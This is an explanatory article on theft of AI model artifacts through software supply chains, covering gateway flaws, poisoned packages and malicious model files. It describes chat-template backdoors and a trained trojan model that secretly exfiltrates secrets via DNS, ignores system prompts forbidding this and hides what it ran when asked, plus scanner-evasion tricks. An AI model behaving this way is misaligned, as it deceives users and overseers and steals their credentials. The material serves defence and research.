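# Theft of AI Model Artifacts Through the Supply Chain, and Recovery After a Breach

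## Model artifacts and the supply chain behind them

An AI developer's supply chain is the software, files, hardware and services made by others that it uses to build its models. A model artifact is any proprietary product of that work: the trained model, copies saved partway through training, the training code and data, the answers to tests that measure the model, and internal documents that describe it. In a supply chain theft, an intruder uses an outdated, unauthorised or compromised part of the supply chain to reach an artifact and copy it out of the developer's systems, a step security staff call exfiltration.

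### What there is to steal

The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they are usually the most valuable single file a developer has. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes them as the end product of everything a developer spends on computing power, data and research. Anyone reproducing the weights independently would have to pay for all of that again. According to the study, a thief needs only enough computing power to run the model, which is far cheaper than training it, and knowledge of the architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The thief can then use the model without restrictions or monitoring. Checkpoints, the copies of the weights that a developer saves during training, are the same kind of file and differ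 from the finished model only in how much training went into them.

Stolen training code and methods help a thief train their own models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, looks at the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper to build. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes a model to people's judgements of its answers. A thief who obtained this method before publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained from then on. Such methods are very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months.

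A stolen training recipe is of little direct use to a group without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, though the group could sell it to someone who has them. Methods are harder to guard than weights because a recipe may exist as code, as an internal document and in the memory of the people who wrote it.

Raw training data is often the least secret part of a dataset, because developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, and others can do the same. A thief cannot get the developer's own work on the data elsewhere. This work includes the filtering rules, the labels, the rankings of good and bad answers, and the examples commissioned from experts. A competitor who has it does not need to pay for the same labour or repeat the experiments that showed which data helped.

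Before a release, developers test a candidate model on sets of questions. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes the resulting scores as part of the evidence for the release decision. Someone who has the answers to these questions can train a model on them, and its score then reflects memory more than ability. If stolen answers reach the public web, they can also end up in the training data for the original developer's next model, and the test then loses its value for that model too.

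Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove to a system who is asking for access. They are not model artifacts, but thieves often take them first. Most are valuable only for the access they give.

### What comes from outside

To train a language model, a developer first collects web pages, licenses data feeds and downloads published datasets. It runs this collection with open-source programs such as Apache Airflow, which schedules the jobs. People then label examples and rank answers on annotation platforms. Developers often hire data contractors to recruit and manage these workers, and a contractor may hold part of the training data on its own systems. Mercor, one of these contractors, has suffered a breach. Once a model is in use, its developer may also train on logs of users' requests and the model's replies, so a theft of training data can expose customers as well as trade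 secrets.

Developers train models on large clusters of graphics processors (GPUs), which they own or rent from a cloud company. The training program relies on a framework such as PyTorch or JAX, which in turn relies on communication libraries and drivers from the chip maker. Engineers usually pack all this into a container image, a file that bundles a program with everything it needs to run. They seldom build the image from scratch, and many start from a base image published by NVIDIA or another supplier. A change to the base image passes into every training job that uses it.

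Many developers also adapt an existing model instead of training one from scratch. They most often download it from Hugging Face, a public hub with more than two million models. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) compares the hub to the public stores from which programmers install software, and cites earlier work finding that language model repositories often depend on packages with known security flaws. Developers also have to trust the smaller parts that come with the models. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists adapters (small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour), tokenizers (which split text into the units a model processes), loading scripts and evaluation scripts. Some model repositories include code that runs as soon as someone loads the model.

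Developers also use other outside software to manage and run models. Experiment trackers such as MLflow record the settings and results of each training run. Model registries store the finished versions. Serving programs such as vLLM run the model for customers, and gateways route requests to different model providers. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) points out that trackers hold data and credentials, and that much of the software around models is new, changes quickly and runs outside well-protected environments.

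Hardware is also part of the supply chain, but it is harder to attack than software. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts how feasible each route of attack would be for five classes of attacker, the same classes RAND uses to grade its security levels. The experts rated software supply chain attacks as highly feasible even for the weakest class, roughly one person with some professional knowledge, several days and up to $1,000. Tampering with hardware requires physical access or a relationship with a manufacturer, which amateurs rarely have. These ratings are judgements of what attackers could do and don't measure how often such attacks have happened.

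### Packages that install other packages

A dependency is a software package that another piece of software needs in order to run. Engineers get most packages from public registries, chiefly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. When an engineer installs a package by name, the installer (pip, for Python) also downloads the packages that one requires, the packages those require, and so on. These additional packages are called transitive dependencies. The engineer may never see their names, yet any of them can run code with the engineer's access rights.

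Cesarano and Monperrus measured these dependencies in a reference stack of 48 open-source projects, all with documented use in production, that covers every job from collecting data to serving a model. The projects declared 4,664 packages as direct dependencies, and tracing those packages' own dependencies to the end of the chain brought the total to 11,508. The projects contained 82.6 million lines of code and the packages another 309 million, so a developer who chooses these projects also brings in almost four times as much code from their dependencies. A real developer's stack will differ from this one. The count is also incomplete because the researchers did not trace the further dependencies of components written in C and C++.

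Attackers exploited the automatic step in late 2022. PyTorch's nightly test versions depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch hosted on its own package index. The attackers uploaded a different package to PyPI under the same name, and when pip was configured to search both indexes, it installed the PyPI copy. This technique is called dependency confusion. The attackers did not need to break into PyTorch, and engineers only had to run an ordinary install command. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, report that the false package collected usernames, network addresses, environment variables and files from the user's home directory, and sent them out.

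### How one credential opens the next system

The attackers' choice of files makes sense given where engineers keep their credentials. Environment variables, which are settings that a program reads from the machine it runs on, often include passwords and access tokens. A home directory may contain keys for logging in to other machines and configuration files for cloud accounts. One laptop can therefore hold the credentials for a dozen systems that are each well protected against outsiders.

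Suppose an intruder finds a token for the company's code repository. The repository contains the training code, which is itself an artifact worth stealing. It may also contain the instructions for the build pipeline (CI/CD), the automated system that tests, builds, signs and publishes software. This work requires broad access. Cesarano and Monperrus note that these systems hold credentials to package registries, model registries and production clusters, and that a single one may build container images, publish packages and export model checkpoints. An intruder who can change the pipeline's instructions can use all of that access and can also insert code into the software it builds. That software will carry a valid signature because the legitimate pipeline signed it.

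The last possibility is that attackers compromise one victim's software and use it to attack those who depend on it. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway through which companies send requests to many different models. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, attackers used a compromised dependency in LiteLLM's build pipeline to publish a release with a back door in early 2026. The release stole cloud credentials, login keys and secrets stored in Kubernetes, a system that manages clusters of machines.

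An intruder can sometimes obtain credentials without running any code. *Securing the AI Agent* describes configuration files that a company exposes on the web by mistake, which can reveal its keys and the addresses of its model providers and help an outsider map its internal systems. A leaked credential works from any computer that can reach the system it opens, until it expires or someone revokes it. Deleting the bad package from the first machine therefore doesn't disable keys that have already been taken.

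### Theft, accidental publication and imitation

News reports use "leak" and "theft" for several different events. In a theft, somebody obtains an artifact without permission. The thief may be an outsider, or an employee who is allowed to open the file but not to pass it on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat both cases as unauthorised.

A developer can release an artifact by accident, as Anthropic did in March 2026 with the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that the company had uploaded about 500,000 lines of code, in roughly 1,900 files, to npm, where it normally publishes only the finished program. Anthropic confirmed the leak and attributed it to human error in packaging the release. It called the mistake "not a security breach" and said that it had exposed no credentials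 or sensitive customer data. The files contained no model weights, but they did include the software that connects the model to other tools and guides its behaviour. A security researcher who spoke to Fortune thought the files could reveal non-public details of Anthropic's internal systems. After such a leak, the developer has no intruder to remove, but the files can help a later attacker, and the developer is no more able to recall the copies than after a theft.

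A competitor can imitate a model without stealing its files by using distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones, but a competitor can do it without permission by sending a model huge numbers of questions. The new model's weights reproduce some of the original's abilities, and the competitor needs no access to the developer's internal systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, published by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI in September 2026, made similar accusations against six companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated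 model-distillation campaign* states that the operators who targeted its models neither broke its encryption nor compromised a database. Developers fight distillation by checking accounts and watching for unusual patterns of questions, which is a separate problem from keeping intruders away from their files.

### The course of a theft

A theft through the supply chain starts with a bad component, such as a program with an unpatched flaw, an unapproved tool or a downloaded model containing malicious code. The component lets the attacker run code on a machine inside the developer's network, with the same permissions the component had. That machine may well not hold the weights, so the code searches for credentials, which the attacker then uses to reach the repository, storage account or cluster where the weights are stored.

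An intruder can quickly copy a file of evaluation answers or a code repository, which is small enough to send out among ordinary traffic. Model weights take longer to copy. Those of leading models already took up terabytes in 2024, and RAND judged that their size made theft easier to monitor or prevent. Once the developer learns of the intrusion, it has to shut the intruder out, rebuild the affected systems, act against any copies in circulation and report to the authorities where the law requires it. If a contractor holds the data, an intruder can copy it from the contractor's systems without entering the developer's, and the developer may have to rely on the contractor to find out what was taken.

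## Outdated and unauthorised software components

Intruders can get in through outdated or unauthorised software components. An outdated component has a publicly known flaw that its user has not patched, and attackers exploit it from outside by sending input that the component handles wrongly. An unauthorised component is either software that the organisation never approved or a package that is not the one its user thinks it is. The victim's own engineer installs such a package, so the attacker doesn't need to break in.

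### From advisory to attack

People who find a security flaw in open-source software usually report it privately to the maintainers, who write a fix and then publish an advisory describing the flaw and the affected versions. The flaw also receives a number in CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws. Users need the advisory to know they should update, but attackers can read it too. Because the code is public, attackers can also compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then search the internet for machines still running the old one. According to Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, a cloud security company's account of attacks on its decoy servers, attackers often start as soon as a fix appears in the code, before the flaw has a CVE number.

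The LiteLLM gateway had several such flaws in 2026. An administrator gives the gateway the company's keys to OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers. The gateway then issues its own "virtual keys" to staff and programs, so they never handle the real ones. A master key controls the whole installation. LiteLLM keeps these keys in a database and in its environment variables.

For each request, the gateway looks up the caller's virtual key in its database. NIST's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, states that versions from 1.81.16 onwards, before the fix in 1.83.7, put the caller's text into the database query itself. An attacker could therefore send database instructions in place of a key and the database would run them, a technique called SQL injection. Because this happened while the key was being checked, the attacker did not need a valid one. Anyone who could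 reach the gateway over the network could read its database, and might also have been able to change it.

Of the three exposed tables that mattered most, one held the virtual keys and the master key, another held the credentials for the model providers, and the third held the gateway's environment variables, which typically include the database password (Clark, 2026, *CVE-2026-42208*). Clark's threat research team at the security company Sysdig recorded the first known attempt to use the flaw, which came 36 hours and seven minutes after the advisory appeared in GitHub's global database, the source of many automatic alerts. LiteLLM's maintainers had published the same advisory on their own repository page almost four days before it reached that database. Teams that watched the page had more than five days to update before the attempt, while those that relied on the alerts had from Friday afternoon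 to early Sunday morning.

The attacker had evidently studied LiteLLM's public code. They queried the three tables that hold secrets and skipped those listing users and teams. When one table name returned nothing, they tried again with the exact capitalisation LiteLLM uses. Sysdig did not see anyone use a stolen key afterwards, and Clark describes the episode as an attempt, not a confirmed compromise.

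CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of flaws it knows attackers have used, and sets deadlines for federal civilian agencies to deal with them. It added the database flaw on 8 May 2026, 12 days after the attempt that Sysdig recorded, and gave agencies three days. A company that waits for a CISA listing before updating may be too late.

### Commands, a hidden dependency and a made-up key

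In June CISA listed another LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-42271, which let attackers run their own commands on the gateway's machine. The flaw was in a feature for connecting models to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. Users could test a connection before saving it, and the test ran whatever command they had supplied. MITRE's *CVE-2026-42271*, the flaw's entry in the CVE catalogue, states that LiteLLM asked only for a valid key and did not check the user's role, so even a key with few privileges would have been enough.

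Researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai then found that attackers did not need a key, because a flaw in Starlette, the small Python framework LiteLLM uses to handle web requests, let them bypass the login check. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) reported that no details of the attacks behind CISA's listing were public, and that nobody had confirmed whether the attackers also used the Starlette flaw. Administrators who had installed LiteLLM also had to keep Starlette up to date, even though they might never have heard of it.

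Wiz writes that outside researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks combining the command flaw with the Starlette flaw. However, CISA's entry for the command flaw, as reproduced by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists its use in ransomware campaigns as "Unknown".

LiteLLM's third exploited flaw, CVE-2026-59822, was also in its tool connections. When a certain check of a caller's key failed, the gateway created an empty user record with no restrictions and let the request through, so a made-up key of one character was enough to reach the connected tools. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026), a record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, dates the publication to 8 July and the fix to version 1.84.0. Administrators who had closed the two earlier flaws by updating to 1.83.7 in April had to update again. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited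 Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reported that CISA added this flaw and the one in Starlette to its catalogue on 2 September.

| Flaw | What an attacker could do | Fixed in | Listed by CISA (2026) | Federal deadline (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42208 | Read the gateway's database without a key | LiteLLM 1.83.7 | 8 May | 11 May |
| CVE-2026-42271 | Run commands on the gateway's machine with any valid key | LiteLLM 1.83.7 | 8 June | 22 June |
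| CVE-2026-48710 | Get round the login check | Starlette 1.0.1 | 2 September | 16 September |
| CVE-2026-59822 | Reach connected tools with a made-up key | LiteLLM 1.84.0 | 2 September | 16 September |

### Why a gateway multiplies the loss

A gateway holds the credentials of everyone who uses it, whereas most programs hold only the few they need for their own work. Clark gives the example of a single database row containing an OpenAI key that can be used to spend tens of thousands of dollars a month, an Anthropic key with administrator rights, and a credential for Amazon's model service. He compares the theft of such a database to the compromise of a cloud account. By default, LiteLLM accepts its virtual keys from any internet address.

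Microsoft (2026) investigated a break-in at a LiteLLM gateway and published its findings in August. It concluded with high confidence that the attackers entered through the gateway's exposed interface, probably by combining the command flaw with the one in Starlette. Their program first read the gateway's environment variables, picked out values that looked like keys or passwords, and sent them to a server the attackers controlled. It tried three ways of sending them, in case the network blocked one.

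The attackers then installed cryptocurrency-mining software and removed rivals' mining programs. The stolen values included the address and password of the gateway's database, which ran on a separate cloud service. The attackers used these to copy the tables of models and virtual keys, and sent the contents out in small pieces. They also added their own login key to an account on the machine. Updating LiteLLM would have closed the flaw, but the attackers could still have used that key to return.

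Microsoft describes two more break-ins, involving other kinds of AI software. In the first, attackers changed RAGFlow, a program that lets language models search an organisation's documents, so that it sent them every provider key an administrator entered from then on. An administrator who entered a replacement key after suspecting a theft would have given them that key too. In the second, attackers used Kestra, which runs automated jobs, to read the environment variables of other programs on the same machine. Microsoft thinks they exploited a flaw that let them bypass Kestra's login.

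A gateway can also expose secrets without being attacked. In March 2026, LiteLLM (2026) reported that its gateway had been writing users' keys into its logs in readable form when certain custom safety filters were in use. Administrators with access to the spending logs could see the keys, as could anyone with access to the monitoring system that received the gateway's records.

These cases are good evidence that attackers steal credentials from gateways, but weaker evidence about the theft of model artifacts. Microsoft's account mentions no stolen weights or training data. A stolen provider key lets the thief use a model at the victim's expense but does not give access to its weights. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction*, another study based on decoy servers, found attackers running their own AI agents through other people's exposed systems to attack third parties. The danger to a developer's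 own models comes mainly from other credentials on the same machine. Wiz notes that a gateway may have permissions in the company's cloud account and connections to internal tools. If those permissions cover the developer's checkpoint storage, an intruder who controls the gateway can copy the checkpoints.

### False packages and unapproved tools

Attackers often give a malicious package a name close to that of a popular one, with a letter missing, a hyphen added or two words swapped. They upload it to a public registry and wait for an engineer to mistype the name or copy it from faulty instructions. The package may contain a working copy of the real one, so the engineer notices nothing wrong. The malicious code runs during installation or when a program first loads the package.

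A company that keeps internal packages on a private index is vulnerable to dependency confusion, the technique behind the torchtriton attack on PyTorch, if its installers also search a public registry. An attacker has to learn the name of an internal package, for example from a published configuration file, and register it on the public registry. Careful typing does not prevent the attack, because the engineer requests the correct name.

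In the PyTorch case of December 2022, users had told pip to search PyTorch's own index in addition to PyPI. Smith and Ingram explain that, with this setting, pip gave priority to the copy on PyPI. That false package contained a hostile program named "triton", after the real software. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) notes in a review of earlier incidents that the attacker could use the program to obtain SSH keys, which give access to other machines. At an AI developer, those machines can include the training cluster.

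The attack affected people who installed PyTorch's test versions. These people tend to work on models or on the framework itself, so their machines are the most useful to a thief. A company can prevent this kind of confusion by having its installers fetch everything from one internal index that holds its private packages and approved copies of public ones.

Staff also bring in genuine software without approval. Clark writes that application teams frequently set up LiteLLM and similar gateways outside security review, and that these may hold keys to production services without anyone monitoring them. An engineer might install a gateway to compare two models, give it a real provider key because that is the quickest way to start, and leave it running when the project ends. If the maintainers later disclose a flaw, the security team will not update that gateway because it is not in their software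 inventory, so the unauthorised tool also becomes outdated.

Default settings make this worse. Wiz lists several popular AI tools that require no password when first installed, including Ollama, which runs models on a user's own machine, and Langflow, which is used to build AI agents. This is convenient on a laptop, but on a server connected to the internet it gives access to anyone who finds the address.

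### How often it happens

Wiz scanned the internet in February 2026 and found 3,074 LiteLLM gateways that anyone could reach. According to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise*, 294 of them (9.6%) accepted the default master key given in LiteLLM's documentation. Of these, 191 required no key at all. Because the owners had never set their own master key, an outsider could control these gateways without exploiting a software flaw, and updating the software would not have helped.

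The scan did not cover gateways inside company networks, which are probably better protected, so the share of all LiteLLM gateways with bad settings may well be lower. It counted gateways belonging to any kind of organisation, and AI developers may do better or worse than the rest. It does not show how many of the gateways ran an outdated version.

Many organisations could be affected. Wiz reports that 90% of the cloud environments it studied run self-hosted AI software, and 63% host their own models. It found LiteLLM in about a third. Wiz sells protection for such systems and uses its own data, so these percentages may not hold for companies in general. They also count installations, most of which may be up to date and approved.

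Zenity's decoy servers recorded nearly 10,000 attempted attacks, including attacks on a critical LiteLLM flaw within five days of its disclosure. Wiz saw attackers use both the command flaw and the made-up key. Decoys show that an exposed, outdated gateway is likely to be attacked soon after a flaw becomes public. They don't show how many real companies lost something, because they record only attacks on themselves.

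### Updating at once or waiting

The usual advice is to install every security update immediately, and the attack on LiteLLM's database flaw supports it. A team that waited a week after the maintainers' advisory would still have been running the vulnerable version when the first attempted attack came. Updating late also creates extra work. Clark advises anyone whose vulnerable gateway was reachable from the internet to assume the database was stolen and replace every key in it, even without signs of an intrusion.

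Updating quickly is also risky, because the newest release may be malicious. Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM in March 2026 and again on 21 October, when the project's own release system built and signed version 1.107.0 with malware inside. LiteLLM withdrew that version the same day and said all previous versions were safe. Companies that updated automatically that morning could have installed it, but waiting a day would have avoided it. Some installers now have a setting that blocks releases younger than a chosen age.

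Another reason to delay updates is that they can introduce ordinary faults. In July 2026 a LiteLLM update broke a cost-saving feature for some users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the affected teams' daily spending doubled or tripled until a fix came out. In September a version marked as stable used so much memory when other systems failed that it repeatedly crashed one customer's gateways. An administrator who has dealt with such faults has good reason to test the next update before installing it, but the gateway stays vulnerable until the update is installed.

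Refusing all updates is worse. After the March attack, LiteLLM hired a security company to examine its gateway, and version 1.83.0 fixed several more flaws. Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) rated one of them critical in *Security Update*. Users who stayed on an old version they trusted avoided the poisoned releases but kept these flaws, which were now public.

An attacker can exploit a known flaw only if they can reach the software, whereas a poisoned release runs inside the company as soon as someone installs it, even if the network is closed to outsiders. Taking the gateway off the public internet, as both Clark and Microsoft recommend, therefore gives a company time to let new releases age. Help Net Security reported that administrators who could not immediately update to fix the command flaw could also block the test feature. These measures are weaker against someone already inside the network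 or an employee with a low-level key.

A company should therefore set different waiting periods for different updates. If attackers can reach a component and its flaw is public, waiting is usually the greater risk, and the company should install the fix within hours or switch the component off. It can hold routine updates for several days, since most of them fix no urgent flaw. Maintainers can make the choice easier by adding a fix to the older version that people already use, as LiteLLM did for the memory fault in September. Users then get a few changed lines instead of a whole new release, although they still have to trust the system that built the patched version.

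## Model files and datasets that carry hostile code

A company that keeps its software up to date can still let an intruder in by loading a model from an untrusted source. A model on a hub such as Hugging Face is usually a folder containing the weights, settings files, a tokenizer, a chat template and sometimes Python scripts. Several of these files are programs or can start one. Attackers have hidden code in weights files and in other files in the folder. Researchers have also trained hostile behaviour into the weights themselves, which leaves no code to find.

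### Weights files that run code

Python has a built-in format, pickle, for saving objects to disk. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include calling a function. Whoever made the file chooses the function, so loading the file can run any command the user has permission to run. PyTorch has traditionally saved weights in this format. Since early 2025 it has refused most such calls by default, but people who use older versions or turn the protection off are still exposed.

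Hugging Face uses a scanner called Picklescan to check pickle files for dangerous calls. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two models on the hub that had evaded it. According to PointGuard AI's *Malicious ML Models Discovered on Hugging Face*, the attackers had used an unusual compression method that hid the contents from the scanner. Loading either model opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker's that lets the attacker issue commands.

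A similar file, disguised as a Qwen2 language model, appeared in March 2026. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that users downloaded it 108 times in three days. The hub's scanners either found "No issue" or had not yet run. The file was 10.2 kilobytes, far too small to hold a language model, so checking its size would have exposed it.

Hugging Face created the safetensors format to avoid the problem. A safetensors file contains a list of the model's arrays of numbers, called tensors, followed by the numbers themselves. The loader reads this data without running any code. It also rejects a file if the listed tensors don't exactly fill the space after the list, so an attacker cannot attach a program to the end, as Düzgün explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026). A developer that accepts only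 safetensors files doesn't have to rely on a scanner to recognise every malicious pickle.

People who run models on their own computers often use a third format, GGUF. It puts everything needed to run a model into one file, usually with the weights stored at lower precision. Pillar Security, which demonstrated attacks on the format in 2025, says this makes the files 50 to 75% smaller. Opening a GGUF file does not run arbitrary code, as opening a pickle file can. However, the file includes the conversation template, and the programs that load it ignore anything after the last tensor. Attackers have used both.

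### Settings files and loading scripts

Some models need code that the standard loading library does not have, so their publishers supply it as Python files. A settings file specifies which files the library should use. Hugging Face's library runs this code only if the user turns on the "trust remote code" option. With the option on, the code runs before the library reads any weights, so storing the weights as safetensors does not stop it from running.

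On 24 November 2026, an attacker uploaded a supposedly fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama that carried hostile code to Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) recounts the case, which researchers at the software company JFrog discovered. An AI agent had built the repository. The code collected credentials and sent them to Hugging Face itself, and a network monitor could easily mistake that traffic for an engineer's ordinary work. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's keys. Five hours later, the same account offered a second model, which contained no weights and drew no warning from Hugging Face. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog saw no sign of a real victim.

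Other attackers ask the user to run a script. In May 2026 a repository copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model almost word for word. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository's loading script fetched and ran a program that steals passwords and other data from Windows computers. The repository received about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours, enough to make it Hugging Face's top trending model (The Hacker News, 2026). The attackers probably inflated these numbers to make the repository look trustworthy, so the download count is a poor measure of how many people ran the script. Six more repositories contained a similar loader.

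Datasets can also contain hostile code. Some come with a script that downloads the raw files and converts them for training, and running it carries the same risk as running a model's loading script. Services that process datasets for their users are targets as well. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face began with a malicious dataset and, according to Free Press Journal's *Explained* (2026), exploited flaws in the company's dataset pipeline.

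A scanner can read these scripts and flag suspicious commands, but hostile loaders are hard to distinguish from legitimate ones because both may download files and run them. In the May case, the script fetched the password stealer from outside the repository. Checks that cover only the weights miss this kind of attack.

Arif and colleagues built a laboratory example that is even harder to spot. They paired a settings file with a script that formats a model's output, and the script altered the output only when values in the two files matched. Neither file looked suspicious alone, so a scanner that examines files one at a time would probably pass both. The method worked across 15 text and image models, but it needs a secret key on the machine where the model runs, which an outside attacker would have to put there first. It also changes only what the user sees, so it is more useful for manipulating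 answers than for stealing files.

### Chat templates and the malspark scan

A chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the single block of text a language model reads. The software that runs the model executes the template before every reply, often in a restricted environment where the template cannot access the operating system. Even then, the template can add text to the conversation that the user never sees, and the model will tend to follow it as an instruction.

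In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to the chat template of each of 18 models, so that a chosen phrase in the user's message made the template insert a hidden instruction. When the instruction was to give wrong but plausible answers, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% with the phrase present and did not measurably change without it. On two benchmarks for AI agents, which can use tools as well as write text, the altered templates redirected the agents' actions despite every defence the benchmarks offered. Filters on the user's input could not catch the hidden instruction because the template added it afterwards. The modified files also passed all of Hugging Face's automated scans.

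These were laboratory tests, but attackers were using the same method on the hub by November 2026. On 26 November, the security project malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories there. Düzgün's report on the results lists five malicious models, all in GGUF format, with a combined 2,428 downloads by the next day. Hugging Face's figure counts downloads rather than the victims mentioned in the report's title, and one person may download a file several times.

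An account called Mir2k had published two of the five, which made up 1,946 of the downloads. Both were "uncensored" versions of existing models, altered to remove their tendency to refuse requests. Each file had a Windows program hidden after the last tensor. The templates were harmless until the day of the scan, when Mir2k replaced them with versions that made the model start every answer with a command. If the user copied the command into a command window, it would extract the hidden program and start it. The program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, take screenshots and give the attacker control of the computer, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). People who downloaded the models before the change received the hidden program but not the template that would have led them to start it.

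The other three models came from an account called timdedid and targeted people who run AI agents. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a false system instruction to download a script and run it. The attack worked only if the user had given the agent permission to run commands. malspark could not recover the final program in the chain, so its purpose is unknown.

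Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found that one of the files was still available that day from Ollama, another source of models, where it had 173 downloads. Disabling a repository also doesn't remove copies that people already have.

The scan found only five malicious models among 226,310 GGUF repositories, or about one in 45,000 (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*). But it covered a single day, and Hugging Face had removed the 13 repositories from the JFrog case two days earlier. malspark also looked for hostile templates and hidden data, but its method could not detect behaviour trained into the weights. The true number of hostile models is therefore probably higher, though nothing in the scan suggests they are common.

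According to ThreatRoundup, antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the Mir2k files. In one file the attackers compressed the program, which removed the patterns antivirus software looks for. In the other they added filler after it, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. A better test is to compare the file's length with the length its header implies, since a normal file has nothing after the last tensor. malspark has released a free tool that makes this comparison, inspects the template and can rebuild a clean file with the same weights.

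Templates are harder to judge, because a hostile line looks much like a legitimate one. But there are few to check, since Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates among 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026. A developer can compare a downloaded template with the original model maker's version and read any lines that differ, or use a trusted copy instead.

### Hostile behaviour in the weights

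A model whose file and template are both clean can still do harm when it runs. In October 2026, two researchers at JFrog demonstrated this with a model that stole a secret from the machine it was working on (Haryati and Zychlinski, *Model-as-a-Trojan*, 2026).

They trained an adapter for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 1,847 example conversations, which took about three hours on one Apple computer. In the examples, if the model had access to a shell, the tool through which an agent runs commands, it started the conversation by running one extra command that read a secret from the machine's environment variables and sent it out. It then answered the user's question normally. Without a shell, the model did nothing unusual, so someone who tested it as an ordinary chatbot would have found nothing wrong.

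The secret left through DNS, the system that looks up the addresses of websites. Each lookup ends at a server run by the domain name's owner, so an attacker who owns a name can receive short messages hidden in requests for it. Companies that run agents in a sandbox, a closed environment with restricted network access, often leave DNS open because much other software needs it. Other researchers have sent data out the same way from ChatGPT's code sandbox and one of Amazon's, and OpenAI and Amazon have since responded with fixes or advice to customers.

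Haryati and Zychlinski tested the model in nine sandbox conditions, with five ways of presenting tools to it in each. It behaved as they intended in all 45 combinations. In 25 of them it was supposed to send the secret, and it issued the command each time. In the other 20 it was supposed to fail quietly or do nothing, for example because there was no network or no shell. Four of the nine conditions simulated faults in the sandbox's own DNS server. The command bypassed that server, so these conditions nearly repeated the basic test.

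| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| System prompt forbids the behaviour | Model issued the command in 20 of 20 trials |
| Firewall blocks everything except DNS | Secret got out in 5 of 6 tool formats |
| DNS server answers only for approved names | Model issued the command, but the secret did not get out |
| User asks the model what it ran | No disclosure in 10 trials |
| Original model without the adapter | No attempts in 24 trials |
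| Short test of ordinary chat and coding tasks | 12 of 12 correct with the adapter, 11 of 12 without |

The comparison with the original model shows that the training caused the behaviour. The results for prompts that forbade it matter most in practice, because they show that a company cannot rely on written instructions to stop a model like this. But the tests covered only one small model, one fake secret and six opening messages. When the researchers presented tools in a format that the model had not seen in training, it issued the command for only two of the six messages. The attack also needs an agent program that runs commands without approval, a secret within reach and a DNS server that will pass on the request. DNS lookups carry very little data, so the method suits stealing a key or password, but not a large weights file.

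Scanners for malicious code cannot find this behaviour, because the file contains only numbers. The same numbers produce the model's useful answers, and nobody yet has a dependable way to find a hidden rule in them. A valid signature would confirm only who published the file. Further training may not remove the behaviour either. Haryati and Zychlinski cite earlier experiments in which hidden behaviours survived several kinds of safety training.

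Defenders have a better chance of catching the model when it acts. The command was identical, down to the spaces, in all 42 cases where the model issued it in the main tests, so anyone logging commands could have searched for it. Another attacker would use a different command. A more general monitor that checks every command before it runs caught every tested case of a similar laboratory attack called SilentCall, with a false alarm rate of 1.73%. The model in that experiment behaved normally until the computer's clock reached a chosen year, so even a long trial with tools switched on might have revealed nothing.

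The malicious repositories in the Hugging Face cases above all relied on code or templates. Training malicious behaviour into a model's weights takes more work, and the behaviour may fail if the victim's setup differs from the one used in training. An attacker who can persuade people to run a script has little reason to make that effort. That could change if developers refuse scripts and pickle files but keep giving downloaded models access to tools.

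### Models that give away their training data

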